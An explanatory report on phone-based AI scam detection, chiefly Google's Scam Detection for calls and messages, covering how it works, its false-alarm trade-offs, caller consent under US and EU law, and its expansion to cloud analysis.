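# On-device AI that monitors private calls and messages to protect users, and how it can be overseen

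## How a phone can judge a private conversation

On-device conversation monitoring uses AI on a person's own phone to check calls or messages and warn of scams or abusive content. An on-device model runs on the phone, so the words it processes need not go to a server. The model is one part of a monitor, the whole system that reads or listens to a conversation and decides whether to act. The monitor's judgement, such as "likely scam", is called its verdict. Phone makers, network operators and at least one government have released such monitors.

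Fraud is the main reason for the recent monitoring tools. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, counted about $16 billion in reported fraud losses in 2025, a record and about 25% more than in 2024. People posing as banks, other businesses or officials took a large part of it, and some of the costliest cases began with a fake security alert. An FTC official pointed out in The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says* that the true sum is higher because many victims never report their losses.

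In a typical case, a woman answers a call from an unknown number. The caller gives the name of her bank, says someone has broken into her account, and urges her to move her savings to a safe account at once. Google demonstrated its own monitor with almost the same story. According to Wccftech's *Google's Gemini Nano Will Warn Users In The Middle Of A Call*, the phone displayed a warning that the call was likely a scam and a reminder that banks never ask customers to move money to keep it safe.

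### From the ring to the alert

The process begins with a trigger, a rule that selects which calls to examine. Google's monitor examines only calls that could be scams and never calls with the user's contacts, according to *New AI-Powered Scam Detection Features to Help Protect You on Android*. The false bank employee is not among the woman's contacts, so the monitor can examine that call. It presumably would not examine a fraudster's call from her friend's stolen phone.

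Next, the monitor has to turn a call's sound into something a model can process, a step that written messages don't need. One way is to transcribe the speech and give the text to a language model. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *It Warned Me Just at the Right Moment*, designed a detector that does this and judges the conversation again after each speaker's turn. The other way is to process the audio without a transcript. Vo, Dinh and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Warning Comes Too Late*, cut the audio into two-second pieces and pass them through a speech encoder, a network that converts sound into lists of numbers. Their model scores overlapping ten-second windows, so the first score arrives ten seconds into the call and a new one follows every two seconds. They timed it on server hardware, not on a phone.

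The detector must then combine these scores into a judgment of the whole call. In Vo and colleagues' model, each window receives a score *y* between 0 and 1, and the score for the call so far is a weighted average in which each window's weight is proportional to e^(*qy*). The number *q* is learned during training. If it is positive, suspicious windows count for more, so several minutes of small talk dilute a single demand for money less. The training data showed only which calls were fraudulent, not when the fraud began, so the early scores are a by-product of learning to classify complete calls.

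The monitor compares the score with a threshold, a fixed value above which it treats the call as a likely scam. On the woman's phone, the score might stay low through the greeting and cross the threshold when the caller asks for the transfer, triggering an alert. Google's *Use Scam Detection* describes an alert in which the phone shows a notification, makes a sound and vibrates, and the user can end the call or tap "Not a scam". Other monitors could block a message, delay a payment or inform someone else.

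### Why the work happens on the phone, and what limits it

The main argument for running the model on the phone is privacy. A call to a bank may reveal account numbers, debts or an illness. Wang, Cheung and colleagues point out in *One Size Fits All?* (2025) that encrypting the call on its way to a server would not keep it private, because the server must decrypt the words before a model can process them.

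The check also has to be fast, because victims often transfer money while the caller is still on the line. Running it on the phone doesn't always help, since a large model can be slower there than on a server. But many messaging apps use end-to-end encryption, which means that only the devices of the people talking can decrypt the messages. The service carrying the messages cannot read them, so any automatic check of the content has to happen on one of those devices rather than on a server.

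A phone has limited computing power and energy for running a language model. In *Sustainability Is Not Linear*, Ehsani, Giamattei and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on a Samsung Galaxy S25 Ultra, an expensive recent phone. The models had between 0.5 billion and 9 billion parameters, the learned numbers that make up a model. All eight ran, but only those with up to about 3 billion parameters responded fast enough for interactive use. The largest took well over ten seconds per request. Producing one summary used about 50 joules of energy on the smallest model and more than 300 on the largest. A one-word verdict takes less computation than a summary, but a monitor may have to produce a new verdict every few seconds throughout the call.

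Google's on-device model, Gemini Nano, is a commercial product with the same limits. In the talk *Gemini Nano on Android*, Google employees Muntenescu and Gaymond (2026) said that the models Google ships are roughly 3 to 4 gigabytes and that running them nonstop would drain the battery fairly quickly. The trigger therefore saves power as well as protecting privacy. By April 2026, Gemini Nano was available on more than 140 million devices, according to Google (2026), mostly expensive devices from the last few years. Under the rules in Google's *Overview of the ML Kit GenAI APIs*, other companies' apps may call the model only while they are in the foreground, and only within a battery quota. Outside developers therefore cannot use this route to build a monitor that runs in the background during a call, though the maker of the operating system can build one.

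Small models are also less accurate, at least when they are general-purpose. Wang and colleagues tested models of 4 billion parameters, small enough for some phones, on transcripts of real Chinese calls. These models classified 62% to 79% of the transcripts correctly, while large cloud models reached 96% to 98%. The small models had no training specific to scam calls. Such training might close part of the gap, though Wang and colleagues note that good labelled recordings are scarce.

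They are even scarcer outside a few languages. Eren, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Audio-Based Detection of Turkish Phone Call Scams*, found that research had dealt almost exclusively with English and other data-rich languages. They assembled the first public Turkish collection of paired recordings and transcripts, covering 100 conversations. The seven commercial language models they tested did consistently better with transcripts than with raw audio. A monitor that relies on transcripts therefore also needs a speech recogniser that works well in the user's language.

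### Counting the errors

Suppose that a monitor examines 1,000 conversations, of which 20 are scams. The numbers in this table are invented.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scam | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Innocent | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of monitored conversations that are harmful, here 20 in 1,000, or 2%. Recall is the share of harmful conversations that the monitor flags, 18 of 20, or 90%. A false positive is an innocent conversation that the monitor flags, and the false positive rate is the share of innocent conversations that it flags, 49 of 980, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are harmful, 18 of 67, or about 27%.

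The last two figures are easy to confuse. The monitor flags one innocent conversation in twenty, but nearly three in four of its alarms are false because almost all conversations are innocent. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, doesn't show this. The monitor in the table is 94.9% accurate, while one that never flagged anything would be 98% accurate.

Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for the other. If the maker raises it, the monitor might flag 14 of the scams and 14 innocent conversations. Precision would rise from 27% to 50% and false alarms would fall from 49 to 14, but missed scams would rise from two to six. Lowering the threshold has the opposite effect. A better model can reduce both kinds of error.

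During a live call, reducing false alarms can also delay warnings. Shen and colleagues first made their detector choose between "fraud" and "safe" after every turn. It flagged a harmless call about rebooking a flight when the agent mentioned a payment. They then allowed it to answer "uncertain" and wait, and it classified the flight call as safe. On artificial dialogues full of suspicious words, one model's precision rose from 70% to 85%, while its recall fell from 100% to 94%. In a scam call from someone posing as a police officer, the warning came at the tenth utterance instead of the sixth. By then, the caller was already asking for identity card details. For the woman talking to someone posing as her bank, a similar delay could mean that the warning comes after she has transferred the money.

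The right threshold for a monitor depends on how much harm each kind of error does. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) argues that a prompt to call the bank back before a large transfer can justify more false alarms than a system that cuts off ordinary calls. The paper also considers a hypothetical defence that stops 90% of attacks and wrongly interferes with 1% of harmless interactions. If one interaction in 100 is an attack, its precision is 47.6%. If one in 1,000 is, the same defence has a precision of only 8.3%. The trigger's third use is therefore to make alerts more precise, because leaving out calls with friends and family raises the base rate of attacks among the calls that remain. Because precision depends on the base rate, a figure from a test with equal numbers of scams and innocent calls is a poor guide to precision in ordinary use.

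### Who receives the verdict

In this design, only the woman in the example learns that her phone has flagged the call. A false alarm interrupts her and may cause an awkward moment with a real bank employee, but she knows the context and can override the monitor. If false alarms come too often, she may start to ignore its warnings or switch it off.

A second design alerts a relative or guardian. The phone might notify a daughter that her mother is probably talking to a fraudster, or a parent that a child has received a nude image. This can help when the user already trusts the caller and dismisses every warning. But it also reveals something about a private conversation to someone who may have power over the user, and the user has to explain herself after a false alarm.

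In the third design, the monitor sends its verdict to a company or the authorities. A false positive can lead to a blocked account or a police inquiry, and the user may not know that anything happened. Even a low false positive rate is serious when the monitor covers millions of people.

In *Important Note*, a blog post written after Google announced its call monitor, Muffett judged such software by whom it serves and whether it leaks even one bit of information to anyone else. He had no objection to Google's monitor, provided that no log or signal left the phone, but he warned that governments could later demand such signals.

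Muffett's post is partly a dispute about the term "client-side scanning", which in its broad technical sense means checking content on the user's device before encryption or after decryption. That covers a system that privately warns the user about a scam in an encrypted message as well as one that reports to the police. Muffett wants to keep the name for systems that serve someone other than the user. Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2021) draw a similar line in *Bugs in our Pockets*. They write that antivirus software also scans a device but protects the user, while the scanning that governments were then proposing acts against the user. Others see less danger, and *Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms* (2022), for example, rates the privacy risk as likely manageable in most cases.

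The recipient of the verdict matters in every deployment because designs with different recipients can use the same trigger, model and threshold, and a software update can change the recipient. Abelson and colleagues make the same point about content, arguing that only policy prevents a scan for illegal images from being used to find other material that interests a government. Such a change is called function creep, the gradual use of a system for purposes beyond the one for which people accepted it. *The concept of function creep* (Koops, 2021) calls it "imperceptibly transformative". Each step looks like a small extension, and the system has become a different one before anybody has debated it.

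### Why the errors stay out of sight

Suppose the caller really did work for the woman's bank. The alert was a false positive, and she taps "Not a scam". Google (2024) promises that no audio or transcript of a call stays on the phone or goes to Google, and that nobody can retrieve the conversation afterwards. This is meant to protect her privacy, but it also means that Google has no recording to show that its monitor was wrong, and a regulator or researcher has even less information.

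There is a partial remedy for messages. According to Google's *Protect yourself with spam & scam detection on your Pixel phone*, a user who receives an alert may choose to share the flagged message with the company. But this sample includes only flagged conversations that users volunteer. Recall remains unknown because users get no alert, and so no invitation to share, when the monitor misses a scam. The shared messages also can't establish the false positive rate, which requires knowing how many innocent conversations were not flagged. The maker can run the model on recordings collected for testing, but those may differ from real calls in language, subject and, above all, the proportion that are scams.

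A change of purpose is just as hard to detect from outside. Abelson and colleagues observe that it is difficult to verify what a scan searches for because mobile operating systems are so opaque. Muffett's approval of Google's monitor depends on its "working as-described", which the phone's user has no practical way to confirm.

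## Google's scam detection during phone calls, and the other caller's consent

Google released a test version of its call monitor, Scam Detection, to English-speaking Pixel owners in the United States in November 2024. By December 2026 it worked in 15 countries and on some Samsung phones. A Pixel owner who turns it on agrees to have her calls checked, but the people who call her have not agreed, and their only sign of the monitoring is a beep.

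### What the user turns on

Scam Detection for phone calls is off by default on Pixel phones, and users can turn it on in the Phone app's settings. They can later turn it off completely, or for a single call from the menu on the call screen. Google's scam check for text messages is on by default. In March 2025, Google explained the difference by saying that call audio is more ephemeral than messages, which the phone already stores.

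Pixel 9 and later phones use Gemini Nano to detect scams. Older phones, back to the Pixel 6, use smaller models, so detection quality may differ between two people with the same setting. Google promises not to keep audio or transcripts in either case.

Even when turned on, the feature does not necessarily check every call from a stranger. Android Authority's *I easily scammed Google's new Scam Detection feature* (2024) describes a journalist's attempts to trigger the test version. Calls from someone outside his contacts and from an internet-based number that had never rung him before didn't start it. It started only when the caller hid his number, and a small shield icon then appeared under the caller's details. The journalist could not start it manually for a call he found suspicious. Google told him more about how the feature works, but he agreed not to publish it because fraudsters could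 use the information. The trigger may well have changed since. On its help page, Google says only that the feature checks "calls that could be scams".

The monitor ignores calls from contacts, so a fraudster can avoid it by faking the number of someone in the user's address book. Sharma's *Google is making Android safer during calls with these latest updates* (2026) reported that Google added a separate feature in June 2026 that looks for callers impersonating contacts. As of August 2026, Scam Detection covered only incoming calls, so a fraudster could leave a message asking the victim to call back and then talk to her without being monitored. Android Authority's *Pixel phones could soon monitor outgoing calls for scams, too* (2026) reported a setting in a test version of the Phone app that would extend detection to outgoing calls. The setting might also lead to monitoring of people who never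 called the user, such as a doctor's receptionist or a helpline volunteer.

When the monitor flagged a call, the journalist heard a short siren and felt intense buzzing. The test version showed a red warning reading "Suspicious activity detected for this call", according to Li in *Pixel Phone app rolls out real-time Scam Detection in beta*. Scam Detection lets the user decide whether to hang up. *Android adds AI-powered scam alerts, hangs up on bank impostors* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a newer Google feature that instead hangs up on callers who falsely claim to be from certain banks.

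### Which phones have it

Google's pages are inconsistent about which phones can use Scam Detection. The help page restricts it to Pixel phones in 13 countries. It works on the Pixel 6 and later in the United States, and on the Pixel 9 and later in Canada, Mexico, Australia, India, Japan, Singapore, the United Kingdom and five members of the European Union. The phone must be in one of these countries and have a SIM card from one of them. But Google's *Staying One Step Ahead* announced in February 2026 that the feature was coming to the Samsung Galaxy S26 in the United States. The help page seems to describe only the Pixel version, and its list of countries is slightly out of date.

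In a more recent account, from December 2026, Sharma lists the Pixel version as available in 15 markets, including new ones such as Indonesia and Poland, and the Samsung version on selected Galaxy phones in the United States, Canada, India and Japan. Those Galaxy phones include Samsung's newest folding models, according to Android Authority's *Scam Detection could be coming to Galaxy S27* (2026), which also reported signs in Samsung's software that older models would get the feature too.

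A more important disagreement is whether the Samsung version is on by default. Google's February announcement describes Scam Detection as off by default, but Samsung's *How to use AI Scam detection on your Galaxy phone* tells American customers that it is on. Samsung's instructions may partly describe something else, because they mention choosing whether to "block or answer" a call, which only makes sense while the phone is still ringing. If Samsung is right about the default, though, some Galaxy owners have their calls monitored without having chosen it. The instructions also don't mention a beep, although there may still be one.

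### How well it works

Google does not appear to have published recall, precision or false positive rates for Scam Detection. It warns on its help page that the feature "is not 100% accurate" and that scammers keep changing their tactics.

The nearest thing to a result is Google's March 2025 statement that Gemini Nano "outperformed other models" during the beta test. Google gave this as its reason for offering the Gemini Nano version to all English-speaking owners of a Pixel 9 or later in the United States. But Google did not say in that statement how large the difference was, or whether Gemini Nano caught more scams, raised fewer false alarms or did both. The comparison was also only with other models, which may have been poor.

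In the same post, Google cited its own research and a survey of beta users as evidence that the alerts had helped people be more cautious and avoid scams. It gave no figures here either. Users in such a survey may report a call from a real bank employee as an avoided scam, because those who hang up after an alert often never find out who the caller was.

In *Staying One Step Ahead*, Google recounts how Majik B., an IT professional in California, took a call that appeared to come from his bank. The caller knew his name and address and described a suspicious charge. After the phone displayed a warning, he hung up, opened his bank's app and found no such charge. This is good evidence that the monitor can work in a real call, and that it can help even someone who knows about scams and is usually careful. But it is a single success chosen by Google, so it can't show how often the monitor works.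 Google also wrote that the feature was helping "millions of users" and that Android's defences protected people from over 10 billion suspected malicious calls and messages a month. The 10 billion figure includes everything that Android blocked or flagged as possible spam, and Google did not say how much of it was malicious.

Google has also paid for comparisons between phones. Leviathan Security Group tested the fraud protections of four phones over a month for its *October 2025 Mobile Platform Security & Fraud Prevention Assessment* (2025). An earlier Leviathan evaluation, from February 2025, gave Android phones the highest scores, but it covered only free features that were on by default, which would exclude call detection on a Pixel. The same restriction applied to a comparison with Counterpoint Research that Google (2025) cited. In December 2026, Google product managers Lee and Farafonova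 (2026) cited another recent evaluation in *New advanced security and scam protection features for Android* to support the claim that Android has the highest level of built-in scam protection. A phone can win such a comparison because of its other features, regardless of its call monitor's error rate.

Android Authority's journalist ran the most direct test, though it was small. Once he had found a way to start the monitor, a colleague called him repeatedly and tried familiar scams. The colleague pretended to be from Chase Bank, promised $500 in gift cards in return for $200 worth, and asked him to wire money to a foreign bank. The phone gave no alert to any of these, even when the journalist slowly read out his Social Security number. Google then supplied a script that it was sure would work. The two men read it twice and got one alert, and on the other attempt the line cut off some of the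 colleague's words.

Google said it wanted the alert to appear only when there was little doubt, because users who saw false alarms would start to ignore it. It had therefore chosen a high threshold and accepted that the monitor would miss more scams. The journalist thought this reasonable and concluded that his colleague had not been a realistic enough scammer. His conclusion is plausible, since a model trained on real fraud might treat a clumsy imitation differently. It is also hard to disprove from outside, because any failed test could have been unrealistic. A handful of calls by two people to a test version in 2024 cannot establish what share of scams the present product catches. But their experience is a good reason not to treat the absence of an alert as a sign that a call is safe, since the monitor may have missed the scam or never started.

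### What a false alarm costs

Google advertises the feature with the example of a scammer who pretends to be from the customer's bank and calls urgently about a problem with her account. Real banks make similar calls. A bank's fraud department shouldn't ask a customer to move her money, but it may ask her to confirm her identity and a recent payment, and it has good reason to sound urgent. If the phone sounds a scam alert at that point and she hangs up, a thief may have more time to use her card.

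Hospital calls are another likely source of false alarms. Some hospitals hide their numbers to protect patients' privacy, and only a hidden number started the monitor in Android Authority's test. A hospital clerk who asks for a date of birth and then mentions an unpaid bill could sound a lot like a fraudster. So could a son who has lost his phone and calls from a stranger's to ask for money. These cases are hypothetical, and Android Authority's test could not show how common they are because the journalist described no innocent calls made while the monitor was running.

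The harm from a false alert depends mostly on what the user does next. Majik B. hung up and checked with his bank through its app, so if the call had been genuine, he would have lost only a few minutes. An alert that leads people to ring back on a number they already trust therefore does fairly little harm even when it is wrong. It does more harm if the user has no such number, if the matter can't wait, or if she decides that a hospital's genuine call is a scam and ignores the next one.

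A low false positive rate can also look very different to a user and to the organisations that call her. Suppose the monitor checks five innocent calls a week for each user and wrongly flags 1% of them. Each user would get a false alarm about once every 20 weeks, but a million users would get 50,000 a week. Many of these would fall on banks, clinics and delivery firms, which have to ring people who haven't saved their numbers. A clerk whose call ends abruptly after a false alarm doesn't find out that she was labelled a likely scammer, and she has no way to contest it.

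### Whether a beep informs the caller

That clerk has also had no say in whether software should analyse her voice. Google's answer is a beep at the start of the call and every few minutes after that, which, according to the help page, lets participants know that the feature is on. Li quotes the test version's settings screen, which explained that the beep tells them "the call is being monitored". But that explanation appears on the user's phone, where the caller can't see it.

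The beep informs only callers who already know what it means. Someone who has worked in a call centre may take it as the traditional signal that a call is being recorded, which Google says is not happening. Another caller might blame a bad line or a low battery. Neither would learn that an AI model was assessing whether they were a scammer. Professional fraudsters are the most likely to learn what the beep means, because they may hear it several times a day, while an honest caller might hear it once a year. Fraudsters who recognise it can hang up and try someone else.

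A Californian court has had to decide whether a beep is enough to establish consent to a call being recorded. In October 2015, Jeremiah Smith answered a call from LoanMe, a lender that was looking for his wife. LoanMe recorded the 18-second call and played a beep after three seconds, but its employee did not mention the recording. Smith sued. LoanMe argued that a person who stays on the line after a beep consents to the recording, and that state law and regulations supported this. In *Smith v LoanMe COA Appellant Reply*, Smith's side questioned whether anyone would know from a beep alone that the other party intends to record.

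The trial judge listened to the call and decided that the beep had given Smith adequate notice. The appeal court decided the case on other grounds, and the California Supreme Court then reversed the appeal court's ruling without settling what counts as notice. ArentFox Schiff's *California Supreme Court Holds that Cellular Eavesdropping Statute Applies to Businesses* suggests that companies might prefer something more explicit than a beep.

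The trial judge's view helps Google somewhat, but people traditionally associate a beep with recording, not with scam detection. A short spoken message, such as "this phone checks calls for scams", would inform far more callers. It would also make some honest people feel accused, which may be why Google chose a beep. A caller who understood the message could ask the user to turn the monitor off for that call, which the menu allows.

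### Consent under American law

Whether the other caller must legally consent depends on where the call takes place. Under a one-party consent rule, it is lawful to intercept or record a conversation if one participant agrees. Most states follow this rule, as does the federal Wiretap Act, except where the purpose is a crime or another legal wrong. The Scam Detection user is a participant, so her decision to turn it on is probably enough under this rule. About a dozen states have some version of an all-party consent rule, which requires everyone in the conversation to agree. One is California, whose Invasion of Privacy Act replaced a one-party rule in 1967.

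The California act contains several prohibitions, and Scam Detection fits some better than others. Section 632.7 covers calls that involve a mobile or cordless phone. In *Smith v. LoanMe, Inc*, Chief Justice Cantil-Sakauye (2021) held that it binds participants in a call as well as outsiders, so a phone's owner can violate it. But she also noted that interception without recording does not violate the section. If the phone keeps nothing, as Google promises, Scam Detection probably does not record in the ordinary sense. A plaintiff could reply that the software has to hold a few seconds of sound to analyse them, and a court would have to decide whether that brief copy counts as a recording.

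Cantil-Sakauye added in a footnote that people who send a text or a fax may be consenting to its recording, since they expect the recipient to have a copy. Google used similar reasoning when it turned scam detection on by default for messages but left it off by default for calls.

Section 632 prohibits using an electronic device to "eavesdrop upon or record" a confidential conversation without everyone's consent. A conversation is confidential if a participant can reasonably expect that nobody is overhearing or recording it. A beep might remove that expectation, but only for a caller who understands what it means.

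Section 631(a) is the hardest for Google to dismiss, because it doesn't require a recording. FBT Gibbons' *CIPA Litigation and the “Technological Capability” to Violate California’s Privacy Laws* explains that it covers an attempt to learn the "contents or meaning" of a communication in transit. Using a model to classify a call as a likely scam is arguably such an attempt, even if the phone deletes every word a second later.

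Google is already defending a claim under this section over a different product, in Ambriz v. Google. Other companies use that product, Cloud Contact Center AI, to answer customers with an automated agent or to assist human staff during calls. Misael Ambriz alleged that Google had used it to wiretap his call to Verizon, the phone company. The Northern District of California rejected his first complaint in its *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss* but let him file another. In February 2025 the court allowed the new complaint, which added plaintiffs, to proceed, according to ZwillGen's *Federal Judge Allows Google Customer Service AI Class Action to Proceed* (2025).

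The parties disputed whether Google was an outsider listening to the call or only the supplier of a tool that Verizon used. Some judges had treated such software as an extension of the company using it, like a tape recorder, unless the supplier used the data for itself. As the law firm Goodwin (2025) explains, the Ambriz court applied a stricter test, under which a supplier was a third party if it had the "capability" to use the data for its own benefit, even if it had never done so.

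Under this test, it matters a great deal that Scam Detection runs on the phone, whereas the contact-centre product is a cloud service. Google can't use a phone conversation that never reaches it, so the monitor looks more like the user's own tool, applied to words that the caller was saying to her anyway. The best counterargument is that Google could give itself access later through a software update. A court might find that too speculative, since the same reasoning would make almost every phone maker a potential eavesdropper. The counterargument would be stronger if the phone already sent Google some information about each call, such as whether it was flagged as a scam.

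Ambriz remains unsettled. In August 2026 the plaintiffs were opposing another attempt by Google to dismiss the case, according to MLex's *Google must face amended US claims in wiretap case, plaintiffs say* (2026). They argued that Google needed consent to intercept the calls and could not get it from the policies of the companies that employed the customer service staff. A caller objecting to Scam Detection could similarly argue that the user's consent covers only the user.

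Other recent rulings have favoured companies. *The Collapse of Capability Theory* (2025) argues that the capability test may not survive Popa, a decision about software that tracks what visitors do on a website. To sue in federal court, a plaintiff must show a concrete injury, and under Popa routine tracking does not cause one unless it collects "embarrassing, invasive, or otherwise private information". A call about a debt or an illness would meet that standard more easily than web browsing, but a caller whose words were deleted within seconds might struggle to show how the analysis injured her.

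In January 2026, a federal court in Illinois dismissed a claim about the AI analysis of calls in Lisota v. Heartland Dental, though the plaintiff may refile it. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reports that the court distinguished the case from ones in which companies had used intercepted content to target advertising, a purpose separate from the service itself. Scam Detection, as Google describes it, would be on the safer side of that distinction unless Google also used the audio to choose advertisements. The firm also notes a newer suit, Thele v. Google, which alleges that Google activated Gemini's "smart features" by default. That kind of complaint could matter for any phone sold with call detection already on.

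### Confidentiality in the European Union

Six of the 15 countries belong to the European Union: France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Poland and Spain. Article 5(1) of the EU's 2002 ePrivacy Directive requires member states to prohibit listening, tapping, storage and other interception or surveillance of communications by anyone other than the users, unless "the users concerned" consent. The plural suggests that both people on a call must consent. Because the article covers listening as well as storage, deleting the audio does not fully address the prohibition.

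Google's best defence is that the article restricts only people other than the users. If the phone is just the user's tool, nobody else is listening. But if Google counts as the listener, because it built the model and decides what the model looks for, it would need the caller's consent too. This is close to the dispute in Ambriz, but the directive has no capability test to help resolve it. Each country also applies the directive through its own law, so the answer could differ between Germany and Ireland.

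The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, exempts what individuals do for purely personal or household reasons. This exemption probably protects a user who checks her own private calls, but it does not automatically protect a company that supplies the tool. Google could argue, though, that it processes no personal data if none leaves the phone.

If the caller's consent is necessary, the beep is unlikely to provide it. EU law requires consent to be informed and unambiguous, and silence does not count. A caller who hears an unexplained tone and keeps talking has probably not consented by that standard, even though a Californian judge found that Jeremiah Smith had consented by doing much the same thing.

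## The spread of Google's scam detection to more apps, the cloud and automatic action

Google previewed its call monitor in May 2024, six months before releasing the first test version. Meredith Whittaker, a former Google employee and president of the foundation behind the encrypted messaging app Signal, called it "incredibly dangerous". She wrote on X that it was a short step from detecting scams to detecting people who seek an abortion, offer resources to LGBTQ people or blow the whistle at a technology company. In her view, the feature "lays the path for centralized, device-level client-side scanning".

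A post on the Privacy Forum mailing list, *More on Google listening to phone calls*, described how governments and courts could order Google to listen for certain words and notify the authorities, either for particular people or for a whole country.

When Google announced scam detection, it said that conversations stayed private because the detection ran on the phone. On-device processing addresses the fear that Google would overhear calls, but not that the model would later be used to detect things other than scams.

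Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had campaigned against Apple's 2021 plan to scan photos for child abuse images, gave a fuller reply to the critics in *Critique of the TechCrunch Article on Google's Call-Scanning AI* (2024). He saw a decisive difference in that Apple had designed its scan to report users, while Google's monitor would alert only the user. He also argued that spam filters and photo apps had examined content on people's own devices for decades without much harm. He found the worry about function creep "somewhat reasonable", but he wanted evidence that Google's policy was changing, and he approved only of a monitor that was "truly completely local".

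Google has since changed its scam detection often enough to test both positions. A monitor can expand to more people, apps and languages, move its processing off the phone, and take stronger action than a warning. None of this requires the two changes critics feared most, which were that the monitor would look for something other than fraud or send its results to someone other than the user.

### More scams, more phones and other companies' apps

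Google Messages, the default texting app on most Android phones, at first checked for scams involving fake parcel deliveries and job offers. In March 2025, Google extended its scam detection to conversations that start innocently and turn into fraud later. An on-device model reads text messages from people outside the user's contacts, and the user can dismiss its warning or report and block the sender. Scam Detection for messages launched in English in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada. It is on by default, so many of the people it protects have probably never decided whether to use it.

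Two months later, *What's New in Android Security and Privacy in 2025* (Kleidermacher, 2025) listed more scams that the feature could detect, including those involving unpaid road tolls, cryptocurrency, gift cards and fake technical support. Kleidermacher, who runs Android security at Google, ended the list with "And more". By early 2026, the feature worked in over 20 countries and in languages including Arabic and Portuguese. On the newest phones in the three original countries, Google had also begun using its on-device Gemini model to look for "romance baiting", in which a fraudster builds a long relationship with the victim before proposing a fake investment. Sharma reported in December 2026 that message scanning was also reaching India and Japan.

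In a bigger change, Pixel phones began checking notifications from other chat apps. When a message arrives in a supported app, the phone checks the notification for signs of fraud, such as a request for personal information. This check is also on by default. Google says the check runs in an isolated environment on the phone and the content stays there unless the user chooses to share it. Simons (2026) reports in *Your Android phone is getting these 4 new anti-scam features* that a suspicious notification carries a "likely scam" label, and that tapping it brings up advice such as not opening links.

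In October 2026, Google announced that the notification check would spread to phones from a dozen other manufacturers, including Xiaomi, OPPO, vivo and Motorola. *Google Brings Powerful Scam Alert Shields to Millions More Android Users* (Kellen, 2026) reported that it would reach hundreds of millions of phones "later this year". If the check is on by default on those phones too, a Google model will read the chat notifications of a very large number of people who didn't ask for it.

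The notification check matters especially for end-to-end encrypted apps, because they have to decrypt a message before showing its text in a notification. The operating system can then read words that the app's maker cannot. An app or its user can keep the text out of notifications, but this makes the notifications less useful. The check resembles the "device-level" scanning that Whittaker warned about. It is also fairly centralised, because one company supplies the detector for many apps and for its competitors' phones. But so far the label appears only on the recipient's screen.

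### From the phone to Google's servers

On 14 October 2026, Google announced Enhanced protection, an optional setting for Google Messages. It had begun to reach users by 23 October, according to Li's *Google Messages rolling out Enhanced Protection mode against spam and scams* (2026). When the setting is on, Google's cloud Gemini models analyse the context of conversations with unknown senders. This cloud analysis supplements the check on the phone and should recognise a fraudster's intentions sooner, according to HelenTech's Japanese report on the announcement, *Google、Android の詐欺対策を強化。Google メッセージに「強化された保護モード」を追加など* (2026).

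It is unclear whether every conversation with a stranger goes to the cloud or only those that the phone's own model flags as doubtful. In the second case, far fewer innocent messages would leave the phone.

Google has a good technical reason for using the cloud. *Google Messages is Getting a Massive Gemini-Powered Scam Defense Upgrade* (Kellen, 2026) describes the targets as sophisticated "slow-burn" scams, whose purpose may become clear only over many messages. A large model can take in more context than a small one, and in tests by Wang and colleagues, large general-purpose models were also more accurate than small ones. Google does not appear to have published how many more scams Enhanced protection catches or how many more false alarms it raises.

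Running the new analysis in the cloud also makes it available on older phones. It works on Pixel phones back to the Pixel 6, and on Samsung's main Galaxy phones from the S24 onwards. Enhanced protection also uses Gemini Nano to check unfamiliar links on the phone itself, which requires at least a Pixel 10 or a Galaxy S26. This check is meant for new websites that aren't yet on any list of dangerous ones.

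The cloud analysis runs in Private AI Compute, Google's system for processing sensitive data on its servers. Pogorelec reports Google's promise that the system encrypts the data and processes it in a secure, dedicated space that nobody else can access, "including Google". If that is true, no information from the messages reaches Google's employees or its other products.

Even so, the user gives up some protection she had when the phone did the work. Google says that its on-device spam detection works without a data connection, so she can confirm that the phone doesn't need to send a message anywhere to judge it. A researcher can also watch the phone for unexpected traffic. With Enhanced protection, encrypted traffic to Google is expected, and watching it won't show whether the server deletes a message or keeps it. Outsiders need evidence about the server itself, and the main candidate is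 remote attestation, in which a computer's hardware provides cryptographic evidence of the software it is running.

End-to-end encryption also guarantees less in this arrangement. Chats between Google Messages users over RCS, the internet-based successor to ordinary texting, are end-to-end encrypted. If Enhanced protection covers these chats, a machine other than the two phones also handles the words. The promise that nobody can read them there may well hold, but the chats' privacy would then depend on Google's servers as well as on the two phones.

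The sender has no say in whether a message goes to the cloud. Suppose a tenant writes to a new landlord about a late payment and mentions an illness. The landlord may have turned on Enhanced protection, but the tenant has not agreed to send medical information to a data centre, and nothing like the beep on calls alerts the tenant. Under the capability test in Ambriz v. Google, the move to the cloud could weaken one of Google's best arguments. Google would presumably reply that Private AI Compute leaves it without that capability.

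The setting does at least require users to choose. In a test version, Gangwar and AssembleDebug (2026), in *Here's how you'll enable Enhanced Protection in Google Messages*, found three options: Enhanced protection, Standard protection and No protection. Only No protection was marked "not recommended". Users can therefore choose Standard protection to keep their messages out of the new cloud analysis and still get scam warnings, although the names may lead them to think this option is inferior rather than more private.

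### What Google and the phone company receive

Messages had reached Google's servers for other reasons before enhanced protection. In June 2024, Google said on a help page that Google Messages sent the content of messages to its servers only if users reported them as spam. By March 2025, it was also saying that it might briefly process the contents of unencrypted messages and use "those signals" to train its spam models.

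When The Stack asked Google what this meant, Google replied that only messages users had flagged as scams went to its servers to train the model. But in May 2026, the help page still described brief processing of unencrypted messages for people whose phones could not filter spam themselves. The two accounts could both be true if Google filters some unreported messages on its servers but trains on full messages only when users report them. It would still be unclear what the "signals" from the other messages contain. Google also uploads links from messages to check whether they are malicious.

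Some information about whom a user messages also leaves the phone. When Spam Protection is on and she exchanges messages with someone outside her address book, Google temporarily stores that person's number. It uses these numbers to identify spammers and says it does not link them to her name or number.

Much more data leaves the phone when the user reports a conversation. Google and the phone company receive the sender's details and recent messages with that sender. The phone company may also receive the number of the person who made the report. This is the clearest case in which someone other than the user learns that a conversation looked like fraud, but the user chooses to make the report. An innocent sender has no say in that choice and may have private messages passed to both companies. Google says it can suspend senders who violate its terms of service.

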